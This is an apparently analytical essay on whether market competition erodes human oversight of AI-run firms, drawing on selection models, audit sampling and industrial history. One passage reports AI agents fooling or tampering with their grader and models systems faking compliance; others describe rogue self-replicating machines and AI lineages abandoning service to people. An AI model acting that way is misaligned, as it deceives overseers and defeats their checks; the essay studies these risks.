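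Buyers can pay for oversight only if they can tell which firms have it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a related problem. Each firm in the model runs one machine and takes market prices as given. People control the electricity, so they can always unplug a machine. With $e$ units of electricity, a machine produces output $f(e)$, but its software determines how that output is divided. The first $h$ units become new machines carrying the same software, and the rest become goods for people.

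The efficient software has $h = 1$, so each machine replaces itself once and then makes goods. If a copying error creates a few machines with a slightly higher $h$, these rogue machines make more copies of themselves and fewer goods. Ely and Szentes ask whether market prices can stop them from spreading.

If everyone can see exactly what software a machine runs, prices can stop rogue software. Buyers pay nothing for rogue machines, so a firm that owns one earns nothing from the extra copies it makes and gives it less electricity. The rogue software then reproduces too slowly to spread. But if rogue machines sold for the same price as efficient ones, they would take over even though everyone could see what software they ran.

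In the more realistic case, buyers see only a noisy signal, which is the number of machines that the seller's machine produced plus a random error between $-a$ and $a$. Let $G(x)$ be the probability that the error is no greater than $x$. An efficient machine never gives a signal above $1 + a$, so a higher one exposes a rogue. Even if buyers scrap every machine exposed in this way, the expected number of surviving copies per rogue machine is

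$$h\,G(1 + a - h)$$

This equals 1 when $h = 1$. As $h$ rises, the number of copies rises in proportion, but the chance of exposure hardly rises at first, because very large errors are rare. Suppose that $a = 0.1$ and that the probability of an error falls steadily with its size, reaching zero at the limits. A machine that makes 1% too many copies is exposed 0.5% of the time and leaves about 1.005 surviving copies, so its software spreads. A machine that makes 5% too many is exposed 12.5% of the time and leaves about 0.92 surviving copies, so its software dies out.

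However accurate the signal is, some deviation is small enough to go undetected. Ely and Szentes prove that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

The model contains no human checkpoints, so applying it to oversight is an inference. A lender that insists on human review can punish a borrower that abolishes it, but will find it much harder to punish one whose reviewers spend slightly less time on each case than they did last year. Each cut saves the borrower little, but the risk of being caught is even smaller. Repeated often enough, such cuts could make oversight ineffective even though everyone was willing to pay for it.

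Two features of the model make this less alarming for firms. First, rogue machines spread slowly. In the example with $a = 0.1$, the most successful ones gain only about 0.5% a generation on the efficient machines, and need some 140 generations to double their relative numbers. Making the signal ten times as accurate would shrink that gain about a hundredfold. Second, buyers judge each machine by a single signal, whereas an auditor who examined the same firm every year could average out the noise and eventually detect a small but persistent deviation.

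### A model in which AI depends on people to recover

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe how selection could preserve behaviour that benefits people even if nobody pays for it in normal times. In their model, AI copies in the same lineage share software and infrastructure, so a single shock can hit them all. A shock occurs in each generation with probability $p$. An aligned copy spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on replicating.

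After a shock, people help aligned copies to recover with probability $s$, and self-directed copies with probability $1 - s$. Human help is worth $h_H$ new copies to each copy that receives it. A lineage may also be able to recover alone, which gives each copy $h_A$ new copies. Because growth compounds, one disastrous generation can undo many good ones, and the winning lineage is the one with the highest average logarithmic growth. When people know to some extent whom they are helping ($s > 1/2$), the share of aligned behaviour in that lineage is

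$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The $p/c$ term is the value of alignment as insurance against shocks. The next term reflects human help that goes to self-directed copies by mistake, and the last reflects the lineage's ability to recover without people.

The aligned share is 20% if shocks occur in 2% of generations, alignment uses 10% of resources, people never make mistakes, and the lineage can't recover without them. The share falls to zero once the lineage's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

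Lo and Zhao then let lineages invest in self-reliance. Each unit of resources invested this way adds $\zeta$ units of recovery capacity, while a unit used to serve people brings $(2s-1)h_H/c$ units of human help. Selection favours whichever return is higher. With shocks in 5% of generations, $s = 0.95$, $c = 0.1$ and $h_H = 1$, it favours self-reliance once $\zeta$ passes 9. At that point the aligned share drops from about 45% to zero, with no gradual decline beforehand.

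*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly concludes that rivalry among AI systems can raise the share of resources that goes to people, but that what people offer becomes worthless once AI no longer depends on them, however many AI systems compete.

Lo and Zhao leave selection among the organizations that use AI to future work, but their reasoning suggests when a firm might keep its checkpoints. A faulty software update or a wave of lawsuits could badly damage an AI-run firm. If banks, customers and former staff rescued only the firms that had kept human review, review would be worth having as insurance, even if it lost money in ordinary years. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models AI agents that choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. It finds that a lineage whose copies always put the task first dies out the first time its environment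 rewards conduct.

That protection would weaken as firms became able to recover alone, for example with large cash reserves or a second AI system from another supplier. Because the switch in the model is abrupt, twenty years of stable oversight would be poor evidence that it would last another five. There is also a free-rider problem. Lo and Zhao show that if everyone shares equally in the benefits of alignment, people who work to identify aligned systems lose out to people who don't. A bank that investigates how its borrowers supervise their AI pays for this work, while other banks benefit from the safer borrowers.

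### Checking fewer decisions while keeping control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in most settings, human approval of every decision becomes a rubber stamp or "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". Hendrycks and Kulveit make a similar prediction, but Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with them about what will replace such approval. They expect firms to use periodic audits, live monitoring, automatic shut-offs, strict limits on what each system can access, and AI that passes uncertain cases to a person. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could also supervise more capable ones. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report on AI agents, also considers alternatives to case-by-case approval.

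If they are right, an industry's oversight level could fall from 100% to 1% while owners stayed firmly in charge. Both camps could then predict the same fall in human checkpoints but disagree about whether it matters.

Checking a small sample works well for frequent, modest errors and badly for rare ones. Suppose an auditor reads 200 of an insurer's 30,000 claims each month. If 1% of all claims are handled wrongly, the auditor has an 87% chance of finding at least one error, and can then have the system fixed. If only three claims are handled wrongly, the chance is about 2%. Missing rare errors is a serious limitation if a single one could bankrupt the firm. Sending unusual cases to a person helps only if the AI recognizes that they are unusual.

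*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports a simulation in which sellers and a shopping platform learn to exploit the AI agents that recommend products to consumers. When consumers ignored 10% of the recommendations and chose the best product themselves, the harm fell by 9%. When they ignored half, it fell by 59%. The harm fell roughly in proportion to the amount of checking, so a little checking removed only a little harm. Sampling inside a firm can probably do more, because these consumers protected only their own purchases, while an auditor who finds a fault can have it corrected for every customer.

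Another weakness of AI-assisted checking is that the systems under review may learn to satisfy the checker. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Harsher penalties don't necessarily help. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, the checker misjudges one system in ten, and the penalty is a cut in how many copies a system can make. Real compliance is the most successful strategy only when the cut is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems do better by ignoring the rules, and above it, they do better by faking compliance.

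Human supervisors also need to understand what they are supervising. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, concludes that people can intervene meaningfully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Agents work quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone reacts. An owner who reads a monthly audit may have full legal authority over the firm but lack the knowledge, visibility and control needed to intervene.

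### Accepting firms without human oversight

Some writers expect human oversight to decline and don't see that as a disaster. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* mentions commentators who want the law to remove people from some decisions entirely, because they think human oversight creates more problems than benefits.

*A brief history of the automated corporation*, the fictional history written as if from 2041, describes one way this might turn out. In it, people at first closely monitor automated work to catch errors, but AI soon takes over most of that supervision too. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Later in the decade, many slow adopters go out of business because they can't compete on price. The feared catastrophes don't happen, and on average, automated firms cause significantly less harm of the kind that leads to lawsuits than the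 human-run firms they replaced.

The scenario shows that oversight and harm can both fall if AI makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. In that case, anyone who values oversight only for preventing harm would have little reason to miss it. But the scenario is explicitly not a prediction, so it is not evidence that automated firms would be safer.

Lawsuits are a narrow measure of harm, however, since they cover only damage that someone can identify, trace to a firm and take to court. In the scenario, many people believe that automated firms are damaging society, but they can't agree on how. Some researchers worry that one event could trigger mass errors, particularly in countries where most firms run the same management software. An average taken before such an event would be a poor measure of that risk.

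The law also does not reach every firm. After scandals in 2036, the United States and the European Union make suppliers of AI services liable for helping clients break the law, and the main suppliers stop doing so. Small suppliers with little capital start serving these clients instead. When the authorities catch the clients, these suppliers go bankrupt, but their owners still make a profit on average.

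## How entrants spread new technology in steel, retail and other industries

Economists have studied whether several earlier technologies spread through new firms or through established firms converting to them. New plants accounted for much of the spread in American steel, while in cement the owners of existing plants accounted for most of it. Such cases help to show when entrants are decisive, and whether removing human checkpoints is the kind of change they tend to lead.

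### Steel, where an old plant could not become a new one

In the second half of the 20th century, American companies made steel in two main ways. An integrated plant heats iron ore, coke and limestone in a blast furnace to produce pig iron, then turns the iron into steel in a second furnace. A minimill melts scrap metal in an electric arc furnace. Minimills work efficiently at a much smaller scale. The average one shipped $153 million of steel a year in 1997 dollars, compared with $647 million for the average integrated plant.

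*Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) traces the spread of minimills using the US Census Bureau's records of individual plants from 1963 to 2002. Steel makes a fairly clean test because the products hardly changed over those 40 years, while production methods did. An integrated plant can't turn into a minimill, so the new technology could gain share only if minimills opened or grew, or if integrated plants shrank or closed.

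Early minimills made low-grade steel, mostly bars used in construction. They could not make sheet steel, which carmakers need, until the mid-1980s, when better furnaces let them make some types. Minimills produced 24% of hot-rolled bar in 1977, 40% in 1982, 68% in 1997 and 81% in 2002. They made only about 15% of sheet in 1997.

These shares imply that minimills' bar shipments grew about 11% a year faster than those of integrated plants between 1977 and 2002. Even with this large advantage, minimills took 25 years to go from a quarter of the market to four fifths. Entrants that started at a fiftieth of the incumbents' size and had the same growth advantage would need almost 40 years to catch up.

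The productivity lead behind this growth was modest. Minimills produced about 7.5% more than integrated plants from the same amount of labour, materials and equipment. The gap was 8.4% between plants owned by the same firm, so differences in company management don't explain it. Energy prices also helped minimills. By 1982, integrated producers were paying almost 20% more for their inputs, mainly because those inputs were more energy-intensive.

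Productivity in the steel industry as a whole rose by 22% between 1963 and 2002. The shift of output from integrated plants to minimills contributed 5.1 percentage points, or 23% of the rise. Improvements at the minimills themselves contributed another 21%, so the new technology was responsible for 44% of the rise. According to the paper's abstract, displacement of the old technology accounts for a third of the growth. That figure is closer to the gain from all shifts of output towards more productive plants, whatever their technology.

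The integrated producers also recovered, raising their productivity by 24% and catching up with the minimills by 2002. Only 9.3 points of that gain came from plants that improved. Another 11.3 points came from output moving to the better integrated plants, and 3.8 from stronger plants replacing weak ones. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker link this to the minimills taking over the bar market. Integrated plants that made bar were less productive than those that made sheet, and more likely to close. A plant that made only sheet in 1963 had a 31% higher probability of surviving to 2002 than one that made only bar, although the estimate for the 78 integrated plants alone is not statistically significant at the usual level.

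Incumbents as a group can therefore appear to have adapted when the ones that couldn't compete have left the industry. This effect could hide a decline in human oversight. If entrants took over the routine decisions, the surviving incumbents would be those that handle difficult cases and have people check most of them. Average oversight among incumbents could then rise even as it fell across the industry.

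Suppose entrants in an insurance market win 68% of small claims and 15% of large ones, the shares that minimills held of steel bar and sheet in 1997. Eight in ten claims are small, and people review 90% of incumbents' claims and 10% of entrants' claims, whatever their size. The industry's oversight level falls from 90% to about 44%. People still review 78% of large claims but only about 36% of small ones, so someone who looked only at large claims would see little change.

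Steel is an imperfect example of new *firms* displacing old ones. About 9% of steel companies owned both minimills and integrated plants, and those companies made 43% of the industry's output. The 44% figure measures the contribution of a new kind of plant, and new companies may have contributed much less.

Steel was also unusual because its productivity grew by 28% between 1972 and 2002, compared with 3% for the median American manufacturing industry. Economists chose to study steel because it had changed dramatically, so it shows what entry can do under favourable conditions rather than its usual effect.

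### Retail, where existing chains opened the new shops

At first sight, entrants seem to matter even more in retail. Between 1987 and 1997, almost all productivity growth in American retailing came from new shops replacing closed ones, whereas net entry supplies about 30% of productivity growth over ten years in manufacturing. Foster and colleagues calculated the retail figure from census records of about 1.5 million shops, measuring productivity as sales per hour worked. By 1997, 70% of the shops in the least productive fifth in 1987 had closed, as had 39% of those in the most productive fifth.

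They could also see which firm owned each shop, and this changes the picture.

| Group of shops | Sales per hour worked (continuing shops in 1987 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Shops open in both years, measured in 1997 | 101 |
| New shops of existing firms | 111 |
| New shops of new firms | 93 |
| Closed shops of firms that stayed in business | 89 |
| Closed shops of firms that shut down | 75 |

Shops that stayed open barely became more productive in ten years. Most of the productivity gain from shops opening and closing came from very unproductive shops closing, and most of the rest came from existing firms opening productive ones. New firms created more than half of the jobs in new shops, but their shops were less productive than shops that were already open. Shops opened by existing firms also tended to improve over their first five years, whereas the surviving shops of new firms hardly did.

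The study counts shops, not firms, so a chain that replaces a poor shop with an efficient one adds to net entry. The retail result therefore shows that change came through new sites, but is much weaker evidence on whether it came through new companies. It also shows that an industry can have many entrants without its average improving much.

The source of productivity gains varied by type of retailer. Productivity at department stores rose by 18%, with more than half of the gain coming from improvements at existing stores. At warehouse clubs and similar general stores, productivity rose by 23% even though existing stores became less productive, because new stores more than made up the loss. That gain came from new stores owned by established chains, while those owned by new firms held productivity back.

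Productivity at catalogue and mail-order houses, by contrast, rose by 39%, and new firms accounted for most of the contribution from new establishments. The number of firms grew from about 6,000 to 9,000. A catalogue business needs a warehouse and a way to take orders but no network of shops, which probably made it easier for newcomers to match established rivals. In this respect, an AI-native insurer that sells through an app is more like a catalogue house than a department store.

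Retail is also a loose precedent for the loss of human attention. Department stores moved towards larger outlets with more self-service in these years. When customers serve themselves, sales per hour worked go up, whether or not the customers are better off. Foster and colleagues call their results exploratory, partly because sales per hour worked leave out so much. A firm that stopped reviewing its AI's decisions would also look more productive at once, and any mistakes would show up later or in someone else's accounts.

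### Cement, where owners rebuilt their plants

Portland cement is the powder that becomes concrete when mixed with water, sand and stone. Producers make it by heating limestone and other materials to about 1,400°C in a rotating kiln, and they spend heavily on fuel. A precalciner kiln uses exhaust gases and an extra combustion chamber to heat the materials before they enter the rotating section. This cuts energy use by 25% to 35%, but the owner has to refit the whole plant to install one.

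Macher, Miller and Osborne (2017), in *Finding Mr. Schumpeter*, followed 460 older American cement kilns from 1973 to 2013. Owners replaced 144 of them with precalciner kilns and closed 244 without a replacement, and the other 72 were still running in 2013. Few companies built plants on new sites, but precalciner kilns still made up 74% of the industry's capacity by then. They took over almost as completely as minimills did in steel bar, mainly because owners replaced or closed older kilns.

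A modern cement plant costs around $800 million to build, so newcomers had no cheap way into the industry, even though they avoided the expense of converting an old plant. They also couldn't start in a low-grade part of the market, because a precalciner kiln makes the same product as an older one. Existing owners could buy the design from specialist engineering firms instead of inventing it themselves.

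In the study, more competition made cement firms slower to adopt a technology that cut their costs. The argument that competition will remove human checkpoints rests on the opposite assumption, that competition speeds up such adoption. A plant with 10% more competitors nearby was roughly 14% to 24% less likely to convert in a given year, and was more likely to close its old kiln. Macher, Miller and Osborne (2021) report the same pattern in the published version, where owners converted most readily when fuel was expensive, local demand was strong and nearby rivals were few.

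Macher and colleagues explain this by scale. In 2013, the fuel for a tonne of cement cost $25.70 in a wet kiln, the least efficient type, and $16.68 in the best precalciner kiln. A plant that made a million tonnes a year would save about $9 million a year by converting. A plant with half the output would save half as much, but converting it would cost more than half as much. A plant that shares its local customers with many rivals may never sell enough to recover that cost. In one version of their model, every firm converts if there are four or fewer firms, and none does if there are eleven or more.

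Whether large incumbents remove human approval before start-ups do depends on the size of the one-off cost. Removing an approval step may cost almost nothing, and it saves money on every decision from the first day. Scale matters more if the firm must first pay for an AI system good enough to work without the step, connect it to old databases and test it on past cases. An insurer with ten million claims a year could recover those costs far more easily than one with ten thousand, so large incumbents would move before start-ups.

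The spread of precalciner kilns reduced the number of cement plants from 159 in 1973 to 95 in 2013. Miller, Osborne and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Market Power*, find that between 1974 and 2019 the industry became more concentrated and producers charged more relative to their costs, but prices didn't rise. They attribute this to the new kilns. An industry can thus abandon old practices while becoming more concentrated, which is nearly the opposite of many new firms gradually displacing the incumbents.

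### Hard disk drives, where incumbents held back

Studies of plants and shops do little to explain why established *firms* are slow to change. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2011) examines that question in the hard disk drive industry, which went through five disk sizes in about two decades. It tracks the world's manufacturers using an annual industry directory published between 1977 and 1999. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to a newer size, and those that did moved about two years later than entrants. In any given year, an incumbent was half as likely as a potential entrant to make the move, after allowing for its region, type of business and other characteristics.

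Igami considers three possible influences. An incumbent that sells a new drive loses some sales of its old one, which economists call cannibalization. It may also face higher or lower switching costs than a newcomer. And it may want to move early, a motive called pre-emption, because each entrant to the new market leaves less profit for the next.

To separate these influences, he studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives in desktop computers between 1981 and 1998. He first estimated how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, and used this to calculate what a firm could earn by making either or both. He then inferred firms' cost of switching from the choices they made. Finally, he simulated the industry with one influence removed at a time.

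Cannibalization contributed most to the delay. When Igami split each simulated incumbent into independent businesses for old and new drives, the gap between entrants and incumbents fell by about half. In the published version, Igami (2017) attributes at least 57% of the gap to cannibalization.

Igami's main estimate is that switching cost an incumbent about $2.0 billion and an entrant about $4.6 billion, so higher switching costs do not explain why incumbents were slow. This finding is less secure than the one about cannibalization because it depends on how much weight firms gave to future profits, which Igami had to assume. At the lowest weight he tried, the estimated cost is slightly higher for incumbents than for entrants.

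Pre-emption, by contrast, shortened the incumbents' lag, which would have been 59% longer without it. Incumbents in the model fear each other as well as newcomers, so the figure does not isolate the threat of entry. But it does show that firms can change their behaviour because of what a rival might do, before that rival has taken any customers. If an insurer removed its human checks to get ahead of start-ups that had not yet launched, a researcher studying market shares would attribute the whole fall in oversight to adaptation.

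The evidence of pressure on rivals is less formal in retail. A McKinsey Global Institute study, which Foster and colleagues cite, credits Wal-Mart with much of retailers' drive to adopt new technology. Wal-Mart competed with grocers, chemists and clothes shops at once, and they responded by copying its methods. It was already an established chain by then, so the pressure did not come from a new entrant.

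In cement, by contrast, Macher and colleagues found little sign that plants hurried to convert before their neighbours did. The average plant had about 20 competitors within reach, so a single conversion may have affected the others too little to be worth hurrying for. Pre-emption is probably strongest where a firm knows who its main rivals are and expects the first mover to keep the gains.

### Whether dropping a human checkpoint is like building a minimill

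Entrants were decisive in spreading new technology in steel because using it required a new plant, a small plant was affordable, and the plant could sell steel bar while its operators learned to make better steel. High conversion costs alone didn't bring new firms into the cement industry, which lacked a similarly cheap way to enter. In disk drives, incumbents could convert more cheaply than entrants, but they had profits from older products to protect.

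AI decisions do have a low-grade starting point. Small refunds, spoiled food and vets' bills are the equivalent of steel bar, because a mistake costs little and each case looks much like the last. But incumbents can start there as easily as entrants. Allianz's German pet insurance automates about half of its claims, not far below the share at Lemonade. This shows that an old insurer can reach a similar level of automation in a suitable line of business without being replaced by a new firm, although the two firms' figures cover different products and don't show that Allianz has kept pace in all its business.

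The biggest difference from steel is that an approval step is usually a software rule, such as one that sends every claim above $500 to a person. A manager can raise that limit to $5,000 in an afternoon. No integrated steelworks could change its technology that easily, and even a cement producer had to rebuild its plant. This difference alone suggests that most of any fall in oversight would come from incumbents changing their own rules.

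The manager can also lower the limit again. An insurer whose AI pays a run of fraudulent claims can restore the human check the next morning, if it still employs people who know how to do the work, whereas a steel company that had closed its blast furnace could not easily go back. The four industries offer no precedent for a change this easy to reverse. Adaptation could therefore raise oversight as well as lower it, and two surveys a year apart might show an industry moving in opposite directions.

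However, a firm that removes the human step may not run well without it. A claims department that has relied on human judgment may never have written down much of what its handlers know. If the AI also can't read the old files or look up a customer's earlier disputes, removing the handlers only means that bad decisions are made faster. An AI-native firm avoids this problem, much as a factory designed for electric motors avoided a similar one. Its advantage will be largest over incumbents with many old systems and unusual contracts.

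Incumbents also have obligations that entrants lack. Some employ people only to review decisions, and may have agreed with a union not to replace them. Their contracts with large clients may require a named person to sign off. A regulator that has supervised a bank's lending for twenty years may expect the bank to explain why it dropped a committee, which a start-up that never had one would not have to do. Public promises, like the one Allianz made about payouts in Australia, can also bind a firm.

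Steel gives some reason not to exaggerate the obstacle that labour agreements pose. Integrated plants paid wages about 6% higher than minimills did, partly because more of their workers belonged to unions, but this added only about 1.2% to their costs. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker also compared minimills and integrated plants that the same company owned in the same state, where union arrangements were usually alike, and the minimills were still much more productive. Labour agreements may matter more for human oversight, though, because the new method consists of removing the jobs.

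Cannibalization, the main cause of delay in disk drives, should be weak in much of the economy. An insurer collects the same premium whether or not a person reads the claim, so it can cut the review without losing revenue. But accounting and law firms that charge by the hour lose fees when they stop checking work by hand. A newcomer that charges a fixed price has no such fees to lose. Established professional firms could therefore keep human review longer than insurers do, and be more exposed to entrants when clients no longer want to pay for it.

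Where obligations or old systems hold an incumbent back, it can still start a new operation, as the retail chains did. An insurer could set up a separate company with its own brand, software and staff, and move customers to it as their policies come up for renewal. Igami's simulation suggests that such a split would also make the firm less reluctant to compete with its own older business. The parent's capital and data would give the new company an advantage over most independent entrants, and the parent could truthfully say that it had removed no human checks from its original operation.

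## How fast markets shift business towards better-performing firms

Steel is an unusually dramatic case. Researchers who study whole economies usually judge firms by productivity, meaning output relative to either the labour or all the inputs a firm uses. They find that business tends to move towards more productive firms, but slowly.

### New firms' share of American growth

*How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2016) estimates how much productivity growth came from firms improving their own products and how much from firms displacing the products of others. It uses census records of almost all private American employers outside farming and mining from 1983 to 2013. The records don't show which product replaced which, so the estimates are based on changes in employment.

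A firm that improves its own product usually adds a few workers, while a firm that takes over a rival's product adds many at once and the rival loses many. New firms' share of jobs limits how much growth they can have contributed. Garcia-Macia and colleagues built these relationships into a model and searched for the mix of innovation that best reproduced ten facts about the economy, such as how many jobs appear and disappear and how often large and small firms close.

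| Source of productivity growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Incumbents displacing other firms' products | 8.4% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Entrants displacing other firms' products | 19.1% | 14.4% | 16.1% |
| Entrants creating new kinds of product | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |

Incumbents therefore supplied about two thirds of growth in the first decade and almost four fifths in the last. In the published version, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) also conclude that most growth came from incumbents. If human oversight changed in the same proportions, most of the change would come from incumbents adapting.

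The middle decade is the most relevant to AI, because productivity grew faster while information technology, which most kinds of firm could use, was spreading through the economy. Established firms improving their own products accounted for almost 80% of the acceleration.

However, an "entrant" in this study is a firm less than five years old, so a company that stayed small for six years and then took over its market would count as an incumbent. The figures therefore understate the role of companies founded within, say, the past fifteen years, which is a more useful definition of "new" for judging whether a new kind of firm can displace an old one.

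Inferring innovation from jobs is also uncertain. In the data for 2003–2013, firms that grew less than threefold created 36% of new jobs, but in the fitted model they created only 21%, which suggests that the model has too much displacement. A check on manufacturing points the other way. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues calculated how many workers each firm would have had if employment had followed productivity, the share of job creation from these smaller expansions fell from 50% to 32%. Some firms may therefore have grown much less than their productivity warranted.

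### How well productivity predicts a firm's growth

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) looks at selection more directly, using data on 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. It first splits each industry's productivity growth into improvements within firms and shifts of employment between them. In the median industry, shifts between firms accounted for 10% of growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in Britain. In Germany the figure was −1%, so jobs moved very slightly towards less productive firms.

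Dosi and colleagues then estimated that, in the median industry, productivity explained between 14% (Britain) and 19% (France) of the difference in firms' sales growth. Lasting differences between firms that the data did not identify, such as strategy or management quality, explained more. They expected the likely errors in their method to exaggerate the role of productivity, so its true role may be even smaller.

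Almost all of this explanatory power came from *changes* in productivity. A firm whose productivity rose by 1% typically had sales growth about 0.2 percentage points higher that year. The previous year's productivity had an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction, so a firm that only kept its existing lead gained almost nothing further. At this rate, an insurer that raised its productivity by 5% by dropping human review would get a one-time sales increase of about 1%. A new insurer that had always worked without review would have almost no continuing advantage in sales growth.

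Dosi and colleagues suggest that they defined industries too broadly, so their results probably understate how much business shifts to more productive firms. A Fiat 500 doesn't compete with a Ferrari, so comparing the two manufacturers' productivity does little to predict which will grow. Likewise, an insurer that automates pet claims has little effect on one that covers ships. Within each segment of the market, though, a more productive firm may well take customers from its close rivals.

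Selection was somewhat stronger among firms with fewer than 250 employees. Shifts of business between firms made up a larger part of productivity growth among these firms than among larger ones in 18 of the 20 British industries compared and 10 of the 11 American ones, but in only 11 of 20 in France and 9 of 16 in Germany. Entrants with few human checkpoints might therefore spread faster in industries with many small firms, such as bookkeeping, than in banking. But the data cover only manufacturing, and don't distinguish firms that opened or closed from firms whose accounts were missing.

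### What happens to new firms

*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) filled part of this gap with a survey of American businesses founded in 2004. The survey tracked them until 2011 and covered services as well as manufacturing. The analysis of growth used the 863 firms that were independent and had complete enough accounts.

Differences in labour productivity explained 19% to 21% of the variation in these young firms' growth. Again, nearly all of this came from changes in productivity. These changes explained about 11% of the variation in high-tech industries and 20% in the rest. Dosi and colleagues suggest that in young industries a better product may matter more than lower costs. If so, an AI-run firm in a new market might not win many customers just by making decisions more cheaply.

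Even among the least productive fifth of firms, about 93% were still in business a year later, compared with about 95% of the most productive fifth. At those rates, a firm would have a 47% chance of surviving ten years in the bottom fifth and a 63% chance of surviving ten years in the top fifth. Of the firms that closed, 29% came from the two most productive fifths. A firm that keeps expensive human checks is at some disadvantage, but this evidence gives little reason to expect it to close soon.

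### Selection on profit and selection on productivity

Customers see a firm's price and product but not its productivity, and the firm survives if it can sell at a profit. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated these influences by studying industries where they could observe both the quantity each producer sold and its price.

Most studies measure productivity in money because they lack data on quantities. Suppose one company processes 120 claims per worker each day for $10 a claim, and another processes 100 for $12. Both take in $1,200 per worker, so they look equally productive, although the first does 20% more work. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that efficient producers tend to charge less. Earlier work had therefore mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand, and understated how much each helps a firm survive. Both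 studies by Dosi and his co-authors have the same problem because they adjust for average prices in an industry but not for each firm's own prices, so they may understate the strength of selection.

The distinction between efficiency and profit matters for human oversight because removing a human checkpoint can make a firm more efficient while weakening demand for its service. Suppose a firm charges clients $10 to handle a claim and spends $8 doing so. Without human review, its cost falls to $7, but clients will now pay only $8.50. The firm is more efficient, yet its profit per claim has fallen from $2 to $1.50. If clients would still pay $9.50, its profit would rise to $2.50. Someone who looked only at efficiency would expect the firm to grow without review in both cases, but its profit rises only in the second.

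Current profit is a poor guide to which new firms will grow. Among American firms founded in 2004, return on sales explained about 1.4% of the variation in growth, and return on assets no more than about 3%. A start-up may lose money because it is failing, or because its investors are paying for low prices and rapid expansion. An AI-run entrant could therefore gain customers for several years before anyone knew whether working without human checks was profitable.

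### The growth advantage of productive plants

A forecast of the spread of AI-run firms needs a growth advantage in percentage points a year, and none of these results gives one. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) comes closest. It uses about two million yearly records of American manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010. It compares each plant's productivity with its industry's average that year, then measures how the plant's employment changed over the following year, counting a closure as the loss of all its jobs.

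The table shows how much faster a plant grew, in percentage points a year, if its productivity was one standard deviation above the average for its industry. Such a plant produced about 49% more than the average plant from the same inputs in high-tech industries, and about 45% more in other manufacturing. Young firms are those under five years old.

| Type of plant | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
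| High-tech, young firm | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| High-tech, mature firm | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Other manufacturing, young firm | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Other manufacturing, mature firm | just over 5 | just over 5 | about half a point lower |

Young firms responded much more strongly than mature ones, but the response weakened after 2000 in every group. In the published version, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) confirm the decline and also find that shocks to firms' productivity became more varied over the same period. Less business moved between firms even though there was more reason for it to move. Employment has also become less responsive to productivity in many European countries.

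Decker and colleagues interpret this as a rise in the costs and obstacles that firms face when they expand or shrink, but they do not establish which obstacles grew. Unproductive plants also became more likely to survive. If the same conditions apply to AI-run firms, they would gain less business by dropping human checks than firms would have gained from the same saving in the 1990s.

### How long entrants would take to reach half a market

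Divide the firms in an industry into those with few human checkpoints and those with many. Let $m$ be the market share of the first group and $g$ its growth advantage. The share then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = g\,m(1-m)$$

This is the two-group case of the replicator equation, in which a firm gains market share if it is fitter than average and loses share if it is less fit. It produces logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The ratio of the first group's share to the second's grows exponentially:

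$$\frac{m_t}{1-m_t} = \frac{m_0}{1-m_0}\,e^{gt}$$

If the firms with few checkpoints start with 2% of the market, the ratio starts at 2/98, or 1/49. They have half the market when the ratio reaches 1, which takes $\ln 49 / g$, or about $3.9/g$, years.

| Growth advantage per year | Years to 10% of the market | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34 | 78 | 122 |
| 10% | 17 | 39 | 61 |
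| 20% | 8 | 19 | 30 |
| 50% | 3 | 8 | 12 |

Growth compounds continuously in this calculation. If it compounded once a year, a 50% advantage would bring the group to half the market in 9.6 years.

The starting share matters less than the growth advantage. With a 20% advantage, a group that started at 0.1% of the market would need about 35 years to reach half of it, and one that started at 10% would need 11.

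The curve starts slowly, so early data would be misleading. Suppose incumbents review 80% of their decisions, the new firms review 10%, and the new firms have a 20% growth advantage. The industry's oversight level starts at just under 79%. After five years it is still 76%, and people reading a survey could easily mistake that for no change. After fifteen years it is 60%, and it is falling by 3.5 percentage points a year around the time the new firms reach half the market.

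The calculation assumes that the growth advantage stays constant, that no firm changes its checkpoints and that the law stays the same. The first assumption looks doubtful, because firms seem to grow when their productivity rises and not simply because it is high. For the advantage to last, firms with few checkpoints would probably have to keep increasing their productivity lead. That could happen if AI kept improving and human reviewers prevented the other firms from using the improvements.

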